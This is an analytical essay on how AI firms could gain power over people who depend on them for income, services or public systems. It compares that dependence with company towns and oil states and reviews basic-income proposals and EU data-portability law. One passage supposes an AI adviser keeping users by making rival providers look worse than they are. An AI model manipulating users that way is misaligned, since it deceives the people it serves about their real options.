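In November 2023, Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, predicted that AI would bring "universal high income" instead of a basic one. He was speaking in public with Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and described a world of plenty in which nobody needed a job. He did not explain who would pay this income or who could cut it off.

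### Funding a state that pays people

In most of the detailed proposals, governments make the payments. For this to happen, legislators would have to pass a tax or take a share of the companies, and AI profits would have to be large enough to support people and hard to move abroad.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, first published in April 2026, offers ideas that the company calls "intentionally early and exploratory". One is a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen, including people "not invested in financial markets", a stake in AI-driven growth (quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*). The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens. The Decoder points out that OpenAI left open where the money would come from. OpenAI also suggested higher taxes on the largest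 capital gains and on lasting profits from AI, and perhaps a tax on automated labour.

By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the United States government 5 percent of the company. Under the plan, other leading American AI companies would do the same, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, and it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals supported it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) notes that Altman has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI.

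A stake of this size would pay people far too little to live on. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so 5 percent was worth about $42.6 billion, or $165 for each American adult. If the fund paid out 4 percent of its value a year, each adult would receive less than $7. Amodei imagines that AI companies and the businesses around them could eventually be worth about $30 trillion. At the same payout rate, 5 percent of that would still pay each adult about $230 a year.

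Amodei has also come to favour public support, though his forecasts about jobs have varied. In January he wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly" against the job market recovering as it had after earlier technologies. In May, according to Fortune (2026), he was more hopeful and said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent could expand to fill people's time. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called lasting job loss "a decent possibility" that might be intrinsic to the technology. He wrote that if it happened on a large scale, many people would probably need long-term income support, and suggested a basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

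Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework alongside that essay, proposing stronger measures as unemployment rises. At about 5 percent unemployment, the government would extend investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies, to all working-age adults. At about 10 percent, it would lengthen unemployment insurance and make monthly payments to people whose insurance had run out. Anthropic concedes that the accounts would grow too slowly to help anyone who lost a job soon. For unemployment beyond historic highs, it mentions basic income and public investment funds, and The Decoder reports that it is willing to pay its "fair share". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of these proposals, the company admits it is less certain about the right answers at that level of unemployment. So far its own money has gone mainly to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy,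 for which Fortune (2026) reported an initial $200 million.

The closest historical parallel to this route is Minamata, where local organisations defended Chisso's waste discharges partly because the company supplied half the city's tax revenue. A government that relied on a few AI firms for most of its revenue might be just as reluctant to restrain them. A broader tax base would make it less dependent on any one firm.

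### Could AI profits cover a basic income?

Nayebi asked how productive AI would have to become for its profits to fund a basic income of $12,000 a year for every American adult, with no new taxes and no new jobs. That would cost about 11 percent of GDP. In simplified form, the condition is

Θ × (1 − c) × R ≥ B

R is AI income as a share of GDP, and c is the share of that income spent on running costs. Θ is the government's share of the rest, and B is the cost of the basic income as a share of GDP. Nayebi sets Θ at 14.5 percent, close to the effective US corporate tax rate, and assumes machines can do 42 percent of tasks.

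Nayebi concludes that AI would need to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. Assuming AI was only as productive as earlier automation in 2025, it would reach that level by about 2028 if its productivity doubled every year and by about 2052 if it doubled every ten years. Raising the government's share to a third would cut the requirement to about three times.

The arithmetic does not support the main result. In Nayebi's lower-cost case, running costs take half of the income from AI, and the government collects 14.5 percent of the rest, or 7.25 percent of the total. Even if AI earned all of the country's income, the government would collect 7.25 percent of GDP, well short of 11 percent. The model exceeds this limit because its formula lets R rise above 100 percent of GDP. With Nayebi's figures, R begins at about 14 percent of GDP, and a fivefold rise in productivity multiplies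 it by about 11, to roughly 160 percent. The dates of 2028 and 2052 have the same flaw.

The version with a higher tax is at least possible. If the government took a third, the income from AI would have to reach about 66 percent of GDP. Nayebi fixes the payment at 11 percent of GDP however large the economy becomes, but economic growth would also help if the payment stayed at $12,000. If GDP doubled, the cost would fall to 5.5 percent of GDP, and today's tax rate would be enough if the income from AI reached about 76 percent of GDP. In either case, most income in the economy would have to come from AI to fund a basic income this way.

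In the model, competition also reduces the profit available to tax. A monopoly can charge more and so has more taxable profit, but most of that advantage disappears once there are three to five firms. Nayebi therefore recommends taking this into account when managing competition. But having fewer firms would also leave people who relied on AI services with fewer alternatives, which the model doesn't account for.

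### Supplying the services people live on

By August 2026 OpenAI had more than one billion active users, according to CTV News, but that figure doesn't measure how much they depend on the service. A better test is what they would lose if it stopped tomorrow and how quickly they could replace it. Most would probably lose some convenience for a few days. When OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users early in 2026, it had just over 50 million subscribers, or about one for every 18 users. People may rely on a free service, but most users had not found the paid version worth buying.

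For AI firms to supply a livelihood in this way, their services would have to replace the doctors, teachers and advisers people use now, and the human alternatives would have to become scarce or expensive. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes that governments treat access to AI as essential infrastructure. This "Right to AI" means affordable, widely available AI and training in how to use it. It would help people who could not otherwise afford AI, but it might also make them dependent on it sooner. Another idea on the list would reduce bundling by separating health care and pensions from people's jobs.

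Some people who work with AI are already closer to depending on an AI firm for their livelihood. CTV News reports that OpenAI has more than two million business customers. A small software company that has built its product around one model could lose much of its income if the provider raised the price or withdrew the model.

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o, a model many people liked for its warm manner, shows how quickly a provider can withdraw something. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5. Users complained loudly, including some who had come to treat the model as a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o again, this time with about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day, but with so many people using ChatGPT, that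 could still have been hundreds of thousands. Users complained again, but the company removed the model in February.

Users' complaints worked once, when OpenAI had misjudged how many customers cared about the model, but failed when few of those customers were left. Users had no right to keep the model, but they got two weeks' notice, longer than the five days many coal miners had to leave their houses. The users also lost much less than the miners did. Their accounts stayed open, newer models were available, and most could earn a living as before.

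They could also go to another company, since Anthropic and Google offer leading models too. The best open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run, are some months behind, and a developer cannot take back a copy that someone has downloaded. CTV News cites reports that OpenAI reached one billion users later in 2026 than it had planned, as rivals grew stronger.

ChatGPT still dominates the consumer market. By OpenAI's own figures, people spent four times as long on ChatGPT in early 2026 as on all other AI apps combined. This could be habit more than lock-in, since someone who uses ChatGPT every day may still be able to switch in an afternoon. Saved conversations and customised tools make switching harder, though portability rules could make it easier.

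### Running the state's systems

An AI firm could also gain power over people who never chose to use it, if its systems decided who received a benefit or a care plan. A government would first have to hand over those decisions, and it would become dependent on the firm if it then lost the staff and knowledge needed to take them back.

British councils, which deliver most local public services, already have few suppliers to choose from. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 officials, practitioners and specialists in mid-2025 about AI in public services. One described a market with "a very small number of specialist providers", which wanted to add their own AI to their products and charge councils for it. Another said councils were "sort of at the mercy of vendors to an extent", because suppliers might take a long time to act on requests for changes. *Fault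 Lines* also reports that Microsoft has won contracts worth over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times as much as Palantir, the next-largest supplier. That total may include a lot of ordinary software, so it is a poor measure of reliance on AI.

The interviews are better evidence of how officials see their suppliers than of what replacing them would cost. But councils also lack people who could build or run an alternative. Only 2 percent of local public-sector staff have a background in data or digital technology, compared with 6 percent across the British public sector. A similar shortage kept many Russian monotowns reliant on the factory after privatisation.

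Basic income could increase this kind of reliance. Anthropic's framework notes that many American states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which could not keep up with the number of claims during the pandemic. Some states took months to introduce emergency extensions. A government that wanted to pay every adult each month would need better systems, and an AI firm might well supply them. The same company could then pay the taxes that funded the income and run the software that determined eligibility.

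Councils have not gone that far. One interviewee said AI should not make decisions that affect benefit payments or claims. But it can still influence the decisions people make. A social worker used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment, and the summary described something completely different. She noticed because she read it. Otherwise, her client might have received the wrong care plan. Some councils have begun building their own tools for children's services, though this is easier for those that already have technical staff.

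## Does the comparison survive if the provider no longer needs people's work?

Coal companies, Soviet factories and large Japanese firms all needed the work of the people who depended on them. A mine could not produce coal without miners, so the owner lost money when they quit or went on strike. A firm whose AI did the work would lose nothing if the people it supported stopped working.

The inequality used so far shows how much worse a provider can make someone's life before that person leaves, but not whether the provider would mind losing them.

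### What a provider loses when someone leaves

Clark, Golder and Golder's *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a government and a citizen. The government has taken something from her, perhaps by raising a tax. She can leave, accept the loss or complain. If she complains, the government can give back what it took or ignore her. A complaint works only if she would rather leave than accept the loss and the government values her staying more than what it took.

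East Germany met only the second condition for most of its history. The government needed its people and built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to keep them, but they could not leave and seldom protested. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, and East Germans could leave through it. Mass protests followed, and the government opened the Wall. People who relied on an AI firm could be in the opposite position, free to leave a provider that did not need them.

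The same reasoning applies to anyone bargaining with a provider. Suppose a person threatens to leave unless the provider grants a concession that would cost it g a month. The threat works only if

V_out − C > V_in and K > g

V_in is the value of staying without the concession, and K is what the provider would lose each month if the person left.

If a skilled miner earns 100 a month and his work brings in 140, the company gains 40 a month by employing him. If he quits and his place stays empty for three months, the company loses 120, and finding and training a replacement costs another 60. Spread over a year, the loss is 15 a month, so he could win a concession worth up to 15 a month. A strike makes this loss larger because the company cannot replace everyone at once, and it loses 40 a month on each striker until it finds new men. This is one reason the coal operators wanted strikers out of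 their houses.

A customer who pays 20 a month for an AI service that costs 8 to run has a K of 12. She has some influence, but less than one might expect from the price of her subscription.

Now suppose the firm pays someone 1,000 a month and gets nothing in return. K is −1,000, so the firm would be better off if he left. Paying him in credit for its own services would reduce the loss but not remove it. If the services cost 300 to supply, the firm would still lose 300 a month. A coal company also got back some of its wages through the store, but it had the coal its workers mined as well.

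People could lose this leverage even if they kept their jobs. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do any job given enough computing power. Wages for essential work settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker. An employer could therefore replace someone who quit for about the same money, and K would be close to zero. If computers supplied 99 times as much computing power as it would take to replace all human work, labour would earn 1 percent of income, and a strike by half of all workers would cut output by half a percent.

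People could still live well on a small share of a much larger economy. Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies, labour's share of income is above the level at which wages would be highest. Decent wages would give people a better alternative to depending on the provider, but not the power to stop production. For a while, workers whose jobs AI could not yet do might have more leverage than ever, because their skills would be scarce.

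### Why losing that leverage could be dangerous

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served people fairly well largely because neither could function without people. About 60 percent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Firms make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people get their money from work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights.

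AI could weaken all of these reasons at once, without anyone planning it. Each firm that replaced its staff would only be keeping up with its competitors. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders or side with a crowd, but automated forces might not.

A government could tax AI firms and support everyone who had lost work. Kulveit and colleagues think this would solve one problem but worsen another. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have to keep those citizens productive and reasonably cooperative. If citizens depended on government payments instead, the government would have economic leverage over them. It would be a provider itself, with far more power to punish people than any coal company had.

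*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, puts more weight on the motives of those in charge. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after people who make them money or can threaten their hold on power. If AI did the work, a company would have no reason to offer good salaries, and a state would get no financial return from schools. Spending that helped keep workers from leaving, like United Fruit's, would be among the first to lose its purpose.

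*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) applies this reasoning to basic income. Industrial countries built welfare states partly to prevent revolution, and an elite that neither needed nor feared the public would have no incentive to pay for a new one. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

### People whom earlier employers did not need

The historical employers also had power over some people whose work they did not need. The most worrying precedent is Chisso's treatment of Minamata's fishing families. Chisso did not need their labour and would have lost nothing if they had moved away. It poisoned them for years and paid them as little compensation as it could until a court intervened.

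Russian factories were slower to abandon people. In 1994, when they no longer needed all their workers, most still offered childcare and health care, though they were spending less on benefits. Support can outlast the need for workers by several years, but the Russian case is too short to show whether it would last for decades.

In Japan, the rule against unfair dismissal protected older employees whose firms would have been better off without them. But those employees had earned their place over long careers, and someone who had never worked for an AI firm would need a different basis for claiming its support.

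### What oil states show

The closest large-scale comparison is with rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources instead of taxes on their people. *Resolving the automation paradox* notes that mineral-rich economies typically have low labour shares, wide gaps in wealth and poor records on democratic freedom.

Rentier states have nevertheless differed greatly in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and both had been very poor when their long-serving autocrats took power in the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

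Eibl and Hertog think rulers share resource income when they fear a revolt. In the inequality, people whose work is worth little to a ruler can still have a high K if they might overthrow him. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI, because a ruler could use surveillance to detect a revolt early and armed drones to defeat it.

Norway is the best-known exception to the pattern. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, warns against expecting other countries to copy it. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, little corruption and a watchful press.

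Other evidence suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before resource wealth. Clark and colleagues argue that resource income helps dictatorships survive but need not undermine established democracies. Canada, Norway, Britain and the United States all had strong democratic institutions before resource money became important. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which *The Intelligence Curse* cites, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

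Drago and Laine suggest watching the sources of government revenue for signs that AI is having the same effect. Their own figures show that revenue sources alone would be a poor guide. Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining. Yet an estimated 73.5 percent of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, after a long history of war and authoritarian rule.

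However, Norway is only a partial test of what would happen if AI did most work. Its government gets about 70 percent of its revenue from sources other than oil, and still needs Norwegians to teach, fight fires and run the ministries. Even the most oil-dependent states need some people to guard the wells and staff the army. Oil also runs out in a way that AI would not, which gives a government like Saudi Arabia's a reason to develop other industries and the workers for them.

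Timing also affects whether people can trust a promise. Clark and colleagues explain that rulers sometimes accept a parliament that limits their power because people with money to invest will not trust a promise of good treatment from a ruler who may need them less later. The ruler has to offer something harder to take back. An AI firm's promise to support people once their work has lost its value has the same weakness, because the firm would have to keep the promise when it no longer needed them.

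### Why the outcome could be better

Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Almost every rich country already pays large sums to elderly, disabled and destitute people whose labour has little market value. This is strong evidence that people can receive much more than their work is worth. But pensioners vote, and many of the workers who support them expect to need a pension themselves. The owners of AI firms would have less reason to expect to live on the payments they funded.

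Votes could protect people whose work is no longer needed. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people will still be able to elect representatives, regulate AI, and tax and redistribute the wealth it creates. A politician who cut payments to half the electorate would probably lose the next election. For the government, K could therefore be high even for someone who cost it 1,000 a month. A firm that paid people directly would not have this reason to treat them well, which is an argument for paying them through a democratic state.

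Chile's farm workers began to vote freely while they still depended on their landlords. In Russia, however, employers still pressured their workers to vote, and Minamata's elected assembly sided with Chisso. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter much less if politicians relied on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what those laws meant.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the forces that speed up people's loss of influence and leave out conflict and organised resistance, which have often changed how societies used a technology. This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but they spend more time on why resistance would be difficult than on what it might achieve.

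Miners in the company towns resisted often, and they had power because they could stop the coal. Minamata's fishermen could not stop production at the Chisso plant, and their march on it did not end the discharge. Resistance to an AI firm would probably be most effective while the firm still needed people as workers or customers. Trammell and Ho describe an extreme way for people to keep a striker's power to stop production, in which each citizen would own some machinery and a switch to turn it off.

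Competition could also protect people. If they got their income in money and could spend it with any provider, firms would have to please them to keep them as customers. Competition held down company-store prices, though it did not help miners against rules that all the mines shared. It also protects people only as customers, so someone else has to make sure they have money to spend.

AI might also make supporting people very cheap. If the cost fell from 1,000 a month to 10, K would rise from −1,000 to −10, and the provider would gain little by abandoning anyone. Charities and small countries could then provide the same support, which would improve people's outside options. But some necessities could stay expensive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy.

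A firm that can afford to be generous may still choose not to be. The Pullman Company could have afforded to lower its workers' rents for a time, but it refused. Services that are cheap to provide could also make control cheaper. If a service cost the firm $10 but was worth $1,000 to the person who relied on it, the firm could gain a great deal of obedience for very little money by threatening to withdraw it.

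The most encouraging difference is that recipients would have no boss to set their hours or transfer them to another city. Many of the worst abuses in company towns, such as banning unions and evicting strikers, would also lose their purpose, because a firm that did not need workers would have no strikes to break.

But a provider may want things other than labour. Chile's landlords used their workers' votes, and an AI firm might want its recipients to oppose a tax or a safety law. That would give it a reason to keep people dependent and to watch what they said. A firm that wanted nothing from them would have little reason to control them or to look after them.

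Not having a boss also doesn't give people a say. Liu argues in *Beyond Redistribution* that basic income would compensate people for automation, but the same few firms would still own the technology and make the decisions about it. Liu adds that companies might automate more aggressively if they knew the state would support the people they replaced.

### Other differences from a company town

The most obvious difference is scale. A coal company controlled a town, but a single AI firm can already serve people all over the world. A change in its terms, or a serious failure, could affect all of them on the same day. Carvalho suggests that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by denying it access to systems it relied on, whereas in the coal towns it was mainly the workers who went on strike.

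Moving might also not get people away from their AI providers. A miner could take a train to another coalfield, but the same few AI firms might serve every country. AI users could still find it much easier to switch providers than miners found it to leave a company town, even with fewer alternatives, because they might not have to leave home.

An AI service may also have far more information about its users than a company store had about its customers. The store's clerk knew what a miner bought and owed, but an AI adviser might have details of a person's health, savings and worries, and that person might ask it for advice about switching providers. People decide whether to leave based on what they believe about V_out and C, so a provider could keep its users without improving its service by making the alternatives look worse than they are. Someone who had come to treat the AI as a friend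 or therapist would also lose that relationship by leaving.

Finally, software is easy to copy. A mine that lost its workers had to find, transport and house new ones, which gave strikers time to win. An AI firm can run another copy of a system for the cost of the computing power. Extending a service to one more person would therefore cost little, and the firm would save little by cutting someone off. With cash payments, however, the firm would save the full amount for each person it removed.

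## What would let people leave an AI provider?

A miner who quit a job in a company town often had to find a new home within days. Someone who leaves an AI provider can stay at home, but may lose years of records and the provider's help.

An assistant that has worked with a family for years may hold its conversations, medical history and children's schoolwork. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that people who leave have to teach a new system their preferences, and that the loss is also psychological if they have confided in the old one. They may also lose unspent credits and linked services such as a calendar or payment card. Anyone who sells work through the provider's marketplace would lose their ratings. Skills can also be specific to one system. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, describes the costs of switching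 for customers who have fitted their data, working methods and staff training to one company's products.

Evidence from users doesn't yet support the claim in *The Memory Wars* (2025) that AI memory is "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created". *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of them, but four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 percent relied on different assistants for different tasks. But trying a second assistant is much easier than giving up the first, and few people have used one long enough to lose much by leaving.

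AI could make switching providers easier. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that AI agents will be able to do the work of switching, such as matching file formats and testing the new connections. People would still face obstacles if the old provider withheld information or if others refused to move.

### Money instead of credits

Credits that cannot be sold tie people to the provider that issues them, much as non-transferable scrip did. Paying people in money removes that tie and lets them save up to leave, which Russian workers paid in goods could not do. Britain and many American states once required employers to pay wages in money, but a payment to someone who does no work is not a wage, so it would probably need a new law.

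A weaker rule would let people sell their credits. If credits sold for 75 percent of face value, a household leaving with 600 credits would lose the value of 150 instead of all 600.

A provider that had to offer people money could get around the rule by making credits more attractive. It might offer 2,000 a month in money or 2,200 in credits, and families short of money would often choose the credits. It could also pay the money into an account it runs and charge for withdrawals. An effective rule would have to limit the bonus for taking credits and ban the withdrawal charge.

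### Taking records and memory along

Since 2018 the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has let people obtain the data they gave a company, in machine-readable form, and pass it to another company. Under regulators' guidance, this right does not cover conclusions the company has drawn from the data. That could exclude much of what makes an AI assistant useful. A parent could take ten thousand messages to a new provider without the assistant's notes on which explanations their daughter understands.

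*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik et al., 2025) argues that European portability rights still serve companies more than individuals, because the data stays in company systems and people must ask for it. It proposes that each person keep their data in a secure space of their own, where competing services could use it with permission. People could then change provider without moving any data. One co-author co-founded Prifina, which promotes this approach, but the criticism of the present law does not depend on the proposal.

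Exported data can already be useful without a new provider's cooperation. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes people giving downloaded records to their own AI agent. It also notes that downloading the data takes effort, processing it costs money, and most people would have to send it to another large AI company. The paper presents these as solvable engineering problems, but a provider that wanted to keep its customers could still make exports slow, incomplete or hard to read.

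### Common standards, phones and banks

A common standard would let a new provider use a customer's records without guessing what they meant. If every medical assistant stored allergies, doses and test results in the same fields, a patient could move them in minutes. Companies have been slow to agree on such standards on their own. In explaining why it regulated cloud services, the EU cited "limited uptake" of voluntary schemes and a general lack of open standards, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Firms could also weaken a standard by following it for basic records and keeping the most useful features in a private format.

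From November 2003, a simple standard let American mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed company. The economist Minjung Park found in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) that average prices then fell by about 1 percent on plans with the fewest minutes, 5 percent on medium plans and 7 percent on the largest. The people who made the most calls presumably gained most because they had the most to lose by changing their number.

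Making it easier to switch does not always lead many people to do so. In September 2013, British banks introduced a service that moves a current account within seven working days and redirects the customer's salary and bills. Three years later, Britain's competition regulator found that only about 3 percent of personal customers changed bank in a year.

A few customers who are ready to leave can protect the rest if a company has to offer everyone the same terms. Company stores posted one price for all their customers. An AI firm might be able to tell who was thinking of leaving and offer a discount only to them. Rules that make leaving easier would then do little for the customers who stayed. An AI's memory is also much harder to standardise than a phone number, which works the same way on every network.

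### What European law requires

The EU's Data Act, whose rules on switching providers took effect on 12 September 2025, gives customers more than a right to download their files. It covers "data processing services", which include cloud infrastructure and online software. According to a guide by HLC, it applies to services sold to consumers as well as businesses. Whether it covers a particular AI assistant depends on whether the assistant meets the legal definition, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises providers to check each of their services separately.

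DLA Piper (2025) explains that customers can end a contract early whatever its terms say, even if they signed it before the Data Act took effect. The contract must list all the data and digital assets they can take with them. Until 12 January 2027, a provider may charge no more than its own costs for the move. *Art. 29 Data Act*, DATUREX's reprint of the provision, shows that it may charge nothing from that date.

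After the ban, providers will still be able to charge for extra help. Deloitte Legal gives the example of converting data into a particular format, which a customer may need. cloudmagazin (2026) notes that providers can also still charge to transfer data out when a customer uses several clouds, which could matter to people who want to divide their tasks between assistants.

Penalties for ending a contract early also remain legal if they are proportionate. Suppose a household has ten months left at 60 a month, and the penalty is half the remaining payments. The household would owe 300, which could be far more than the cost of transferring its files.

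The old provider must supply information, technical support and, where appropriate, tools, but it does not have to rebuild its service elsewhere (Faegre Drinker, 2025) or make the new service work as well as its own. A family could therefore receive all its files and still have a new tutor that taught badly for a month.

The rules may soon be looser for some providers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exemptions for smaller firms and custom-made services. Taylor Wessing reports that the ban on switching charges would still apply to both, and that the exemption for custom-made services would cover only contracts from before 12 September 2025. A European Parliament (2026) committee opinion warned that broad exemptions could weaken people's right to move their data. According to Greenberg Traurig, the EU member governments' draft, still under negotiation in the summer of 2026,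 would state explicitly that providers may charge early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts.

The exemptions would make little difference to customers of the largest AI firms, because those firms are not small and mostly sell standard products. The exemptions could matter more to a government agency that had ordered a custom system for paying benefits, and to everyone who received those benefits.

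### Bans on tying

Tying means making one service a condition of another. A provider might give medical advice only to families who also used its school, so a family could not replace a poor school without changing doctors too. The EU's Digital Markets Act bans some kinds of tying and requires portability, but only for companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" in listed types of service.

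The Digital Markets Act's list does not name AI assistants. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, explains that the Act can cover a standalone AI service only if it fits an existing category, such as search engines, web browsers or virtual assistants. The European Commission's *Review highlights Digital Markets Act remains fit for purpose* (2026) announced in April that the Act needed no overhaul. In June, *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported that large technology companies were giving EU officials user figures for their assistants.

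The Commission is also examining suppliers of computing power. In late 2025 it began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, as Pinsent Masons reports. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into whether the Act deals effectively with practices such as bundling and unbalanced contract terms in cloud computing.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits of its search function. These duties may make the service safer, but they do not help anyone move to another provider. The decision shows that officials can treat a chatbot as a search engine, which might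 make it easier to bring ChatGPT under the Digital Markets Act.

Even a complete ban on tying would be hard to enforce against bundle discounts. A firm could charge 100 for medical advice and schooling together and 95 for either one alone. Customers could still buy only schooling, but almost nobody would, because adding medical advice would cost just 5 more.

### Open and public models as a fallback

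Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has a fallback that no provider can withdraw, and can keep their records at home too. But someone has to maintain the model, and a family relying on it for medical advice may have nobody to hold responsible for a mistake. The fallback would also become less useful if developers stopped releasing new open models.

A government could instead run a public service on an open model, for people who lacked the equipment to run one themselves or had fallen out with a commercial provider. This would give them a better alternative, but they would still lose as much by moving. It would also make the state their provider, so the service would need protection from political interference.

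### One household's exit cost

Suppose a firm gives a household 2,000 a month, 1,400 in money and 600 in credits for the firm's own medical advice and schooling. If the household uses a rival for either service, the firm pays 150 less in money. A rival offers both services at the same price and quality. Moving would also mean repeating medical tests for 1,200, reassessing the children for 960, and learning the new system, which would take time worth 360. Spread over a year, those one-off costs are 100, 80 and 30 a month.

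Each row of the table adds one rule to those above it. The figures are invented, and show monthly losses from moving both services.

| Rule added | Credits | Payment cut | Medical records | School records | New system | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 150 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 960 |
| Payment in money | 0 | 150 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 360 |
| No tying | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 210 |
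| Export of data and memory | 0 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 120 |
| Common standards | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Open or public model | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

With no rules, the firm could make its doctor and school worse by up to 960 a month before the household would be better off with the rival, and all the rules together reduce that to 50. The fallback model leaves the exit cost at 50, but it would limit the damage if the rival closed or raised its prices.

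Export rights alone would reduce the cost of leaving only from 960 to 870, because the household would still lose its credits and part of its payment. European law has so far dealt mainly with moving data, which is one of the smaller costs in this example.

None of these rules helps the household replace its income. If it cut all ties with the firm, it would lose the full 2,000 a month unless someone else agreed to pay, even if its records were perfectly portable.

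### Does the freedom to leave justify the power?

Even if leaving became easy, a provider could not rightly claim that everyone who stayed had accepted its rules, according to the philosopher Seth Lazar. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) argues that search engines, social media, chatbots and other systems through which people now deal with one another govern their users, because they set and enforce the rules for what those users can do.

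Lazar argues that one person's consent means little when other people's choices decide the outcome. If nearly everyone shares their medical data with a provider, the provider may be able to predict a lot about the few who refuse. Those few might as well agree and get the service, but their agreement would not show that they approved.

Staying with a provider implies consent only if the user had a reasonable alternative. In Lazar's words, "a choice between awful regimes cannot confer authority on either". But if even one rival is careful, a careless provider could defend itself by saying that its users were free to join that rival. It would then benefit from the rival's spending on fair procedures without matching it.

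Lazar's deepest objection is that a company that tells people to accept its rules or leave is not treating them as equals, and gives them no part in deciding the rules they live under. This objection would apply even if every provider behaved well. Anderson made a similar point about employers. Lazar thinks that power over important parts of life needs democratic authorisation, and that people must be able to resist it without leaving. He adds that very easy exit can make good government harder. For instance, a provider that banned fraud might lose the fraudsters to one that did not.

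Defenders of markets reply that a firm facing real competition has little power that needs justifying. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, describes market power as the ability to impose terms that would be unprofitable if customers could go to "more accommodating rivals". In *Antitrust and Platform Monopoly*, the legal scholar Hovenkamp argues that large consumer platforms such as Amazon and Google are not natural winner-take-all businesses, and must either compete on merit or shut rivals out. If that is right, competition law can deal with the firms that shut rivals out, and users may not need a vote on every rule.

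The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta doubts that competition policy can solve the problem. As Ergen (2024) explains in a review of his work, it is unclear how more competition would help if a platform is valuable mainly because it governs a market well.

The market reply is persuasive for services that people can easily do without. Competition kept company-store prices close to those of other shops, so miners did not need a vote on the price of flour. The reply is much weaker for the household in the example, which could change its doctor and its school but not the source of its income. It also answers a different question from Lazar's, because competition may make a provider treat people well without giving them a say.

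### When rivals offer the same bad terms

Competition improves only the terms that customers notice. Zou found that users would pay $11.20 a month to stop people at the company reading their conversations. Almost all users worried about privacy, but whether they protected themselves depended more on knowing a provider's policy than on how worried they were. So a firm that offered better privacy might win few customers, even though many would pay for it.

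Suppose a provider has 10 million users and earns 12 a month from each, including 2 from a clause that lets it sell information about them. Without the clause it would earn 10 from each, so it would need 2 million more users to keep the same income. If only 500,000 people noticed the change and joined, its monthly income would fall from 120 million to 105 million. Every rival could make the same calculation and keep the clause without colluding.

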